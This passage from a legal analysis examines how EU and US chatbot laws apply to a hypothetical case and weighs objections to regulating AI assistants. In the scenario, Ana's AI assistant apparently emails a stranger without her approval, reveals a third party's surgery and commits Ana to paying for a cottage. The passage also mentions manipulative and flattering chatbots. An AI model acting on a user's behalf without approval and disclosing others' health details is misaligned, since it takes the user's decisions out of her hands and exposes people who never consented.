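| Law | What it requires here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | The company must make the assistant tell Ruth that it is AI and, under the guidelines, that it acts for Ana | Whether Ana approved the message |
| GDPR | The company needs a lawful basis for using Clara's health details | Ana's own conduct, which is purely personal |
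| California's bot law | Probably nothing, because Ana still writes much of her own mail | Accounts that a person and software share |
| AB 1609 | Nothing, because Ana is not a business | Assistants that work for customers |
| California's companion law | Nothing for Ruth or Clara, who are not users | People the chatbot contacts or mentions |
| California's wiretapping law | Probably nothing for delivered email, but consent from both sides if the assistant recorded a call | What happens to a message after delivery |
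| Contract law | Ana most likely has to pay for the cottage | Whether she could recover a loss from the company |

If Ana had read the email and sent it herself, the company would not have had to label it in Europe. Ruth would have lost little, because a person would have taken responsibility for the words. But a stranger would still have learned about Clara's surgery. Ana's approval protects Ana and Ruth, but Clara's privacy depends on Ana's tact or on a design that withholds such details.

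The example also shows how little the law limits proactive conduct. None of these laws requires an assistant to get approval before it emails a stranger. They mostly regulate what a chatbot reveals about itself, or what it says to a child. The European guidelines require an agent to identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it requests authorisation, but they don't specify when it must do so. An adult who gets a daily "just thinking of you" message from an app can turn to general rules against unfair business practices. The EU also bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but a message that wastes ten minutes would fall well short of that threshold.

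Clara has the weakest position of the three. She may never find out what happened, and her best legal protection, the GDPR, depends mainly on her knowing to exercise her rights. A regulator could act without a complaint from her, for instance by checking whether companies train models on the messages of people who are not their users.

### Objections

Some critics will argue that rules about what a chatbot may say restrict free speech. The American constitution makes this a serious objection to New York's law, which limits opinions and flattery. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an earlier draft prohibited flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The final version drops that condition and doesn't define flattery, so a tutoring chatbot that tells a pupil "That's a smart question" might be breaking the law.

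Disclosure rules are less likely to be struck down, because the Supreme Court has long let states require businesses to include plain facts in their advertising. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage. Even if other courts rule that chatbot output is protected, a state can probably still forbid a company's chatbot to claim to be human, because the claim is a false statement about a product.

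Age checks affect adults too. New York's law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18, but a company must check an adult's age before offering them the twelve features. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addresses an earlier version, argues that this in effect requires checks on everyone. It also warns that pupils from poorer families could lose AI tools they use in place of a private tutor. The law exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant used for homework doesn't qualify.

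As safeguards, the law requires companies to offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data afterwards. Companies can avoid the checks by leaving the features out for everyone. An adult who wants help with a spreadsheet would lose little without these features, but one who relies on an assistant to remember details of an illness would have to either prove their age or explain the illness again each day.

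Businesses also complain about conflicting rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills about chatbots in 37 states this year. A single federal law would be simpler. But *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has done little and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Without state laws, there would therefore probably be no law, at least for now. The conflict is also smaller than the number of bills suggests. A chatbot that never claims to be human would satisfy that part of every state's rules, at very little cost to an honest company.

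Rigid rules can make a service worse, as business groups argued about AB 1609. CalChamber (2026) warned that time limits would rush staff into mistakes and put customers' data at risk. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to the bill's limit, five minutes at the time, for reaching a human. Lawmakers responded by extending the limit to 15 minutes, allowing appointments and accepting good-faith efforts. They also dropped the requirement that companies without a telephone service create one.

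Those concessions strengthen the opposite complaint, that enforcement is weak. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, notes that only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and that customers who secretly record a call as evidence may themselves break California's recording law. Doctorow also criticises the exemptions for hospitals, credit reporting agencies, and phone and internet companies, though the text exempts phone companies only for services that comply with the state's separate telecommunications rules. The largest penalty, $10,000 for a repeated violation, is 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. It would deter companies only if courts counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

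Other laws carry heavier penalties. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and it will run a website for complaints. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities will handle most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office handles certain cases, including systems whose maker also built the underlying model. US states can also use consumer laws that don't mention AI. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

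All these bodies depend on someone noticing a violation. A parent can read a child's chat and report it, but Ruth has no reason to complain about an email she thinks Ana wrote.
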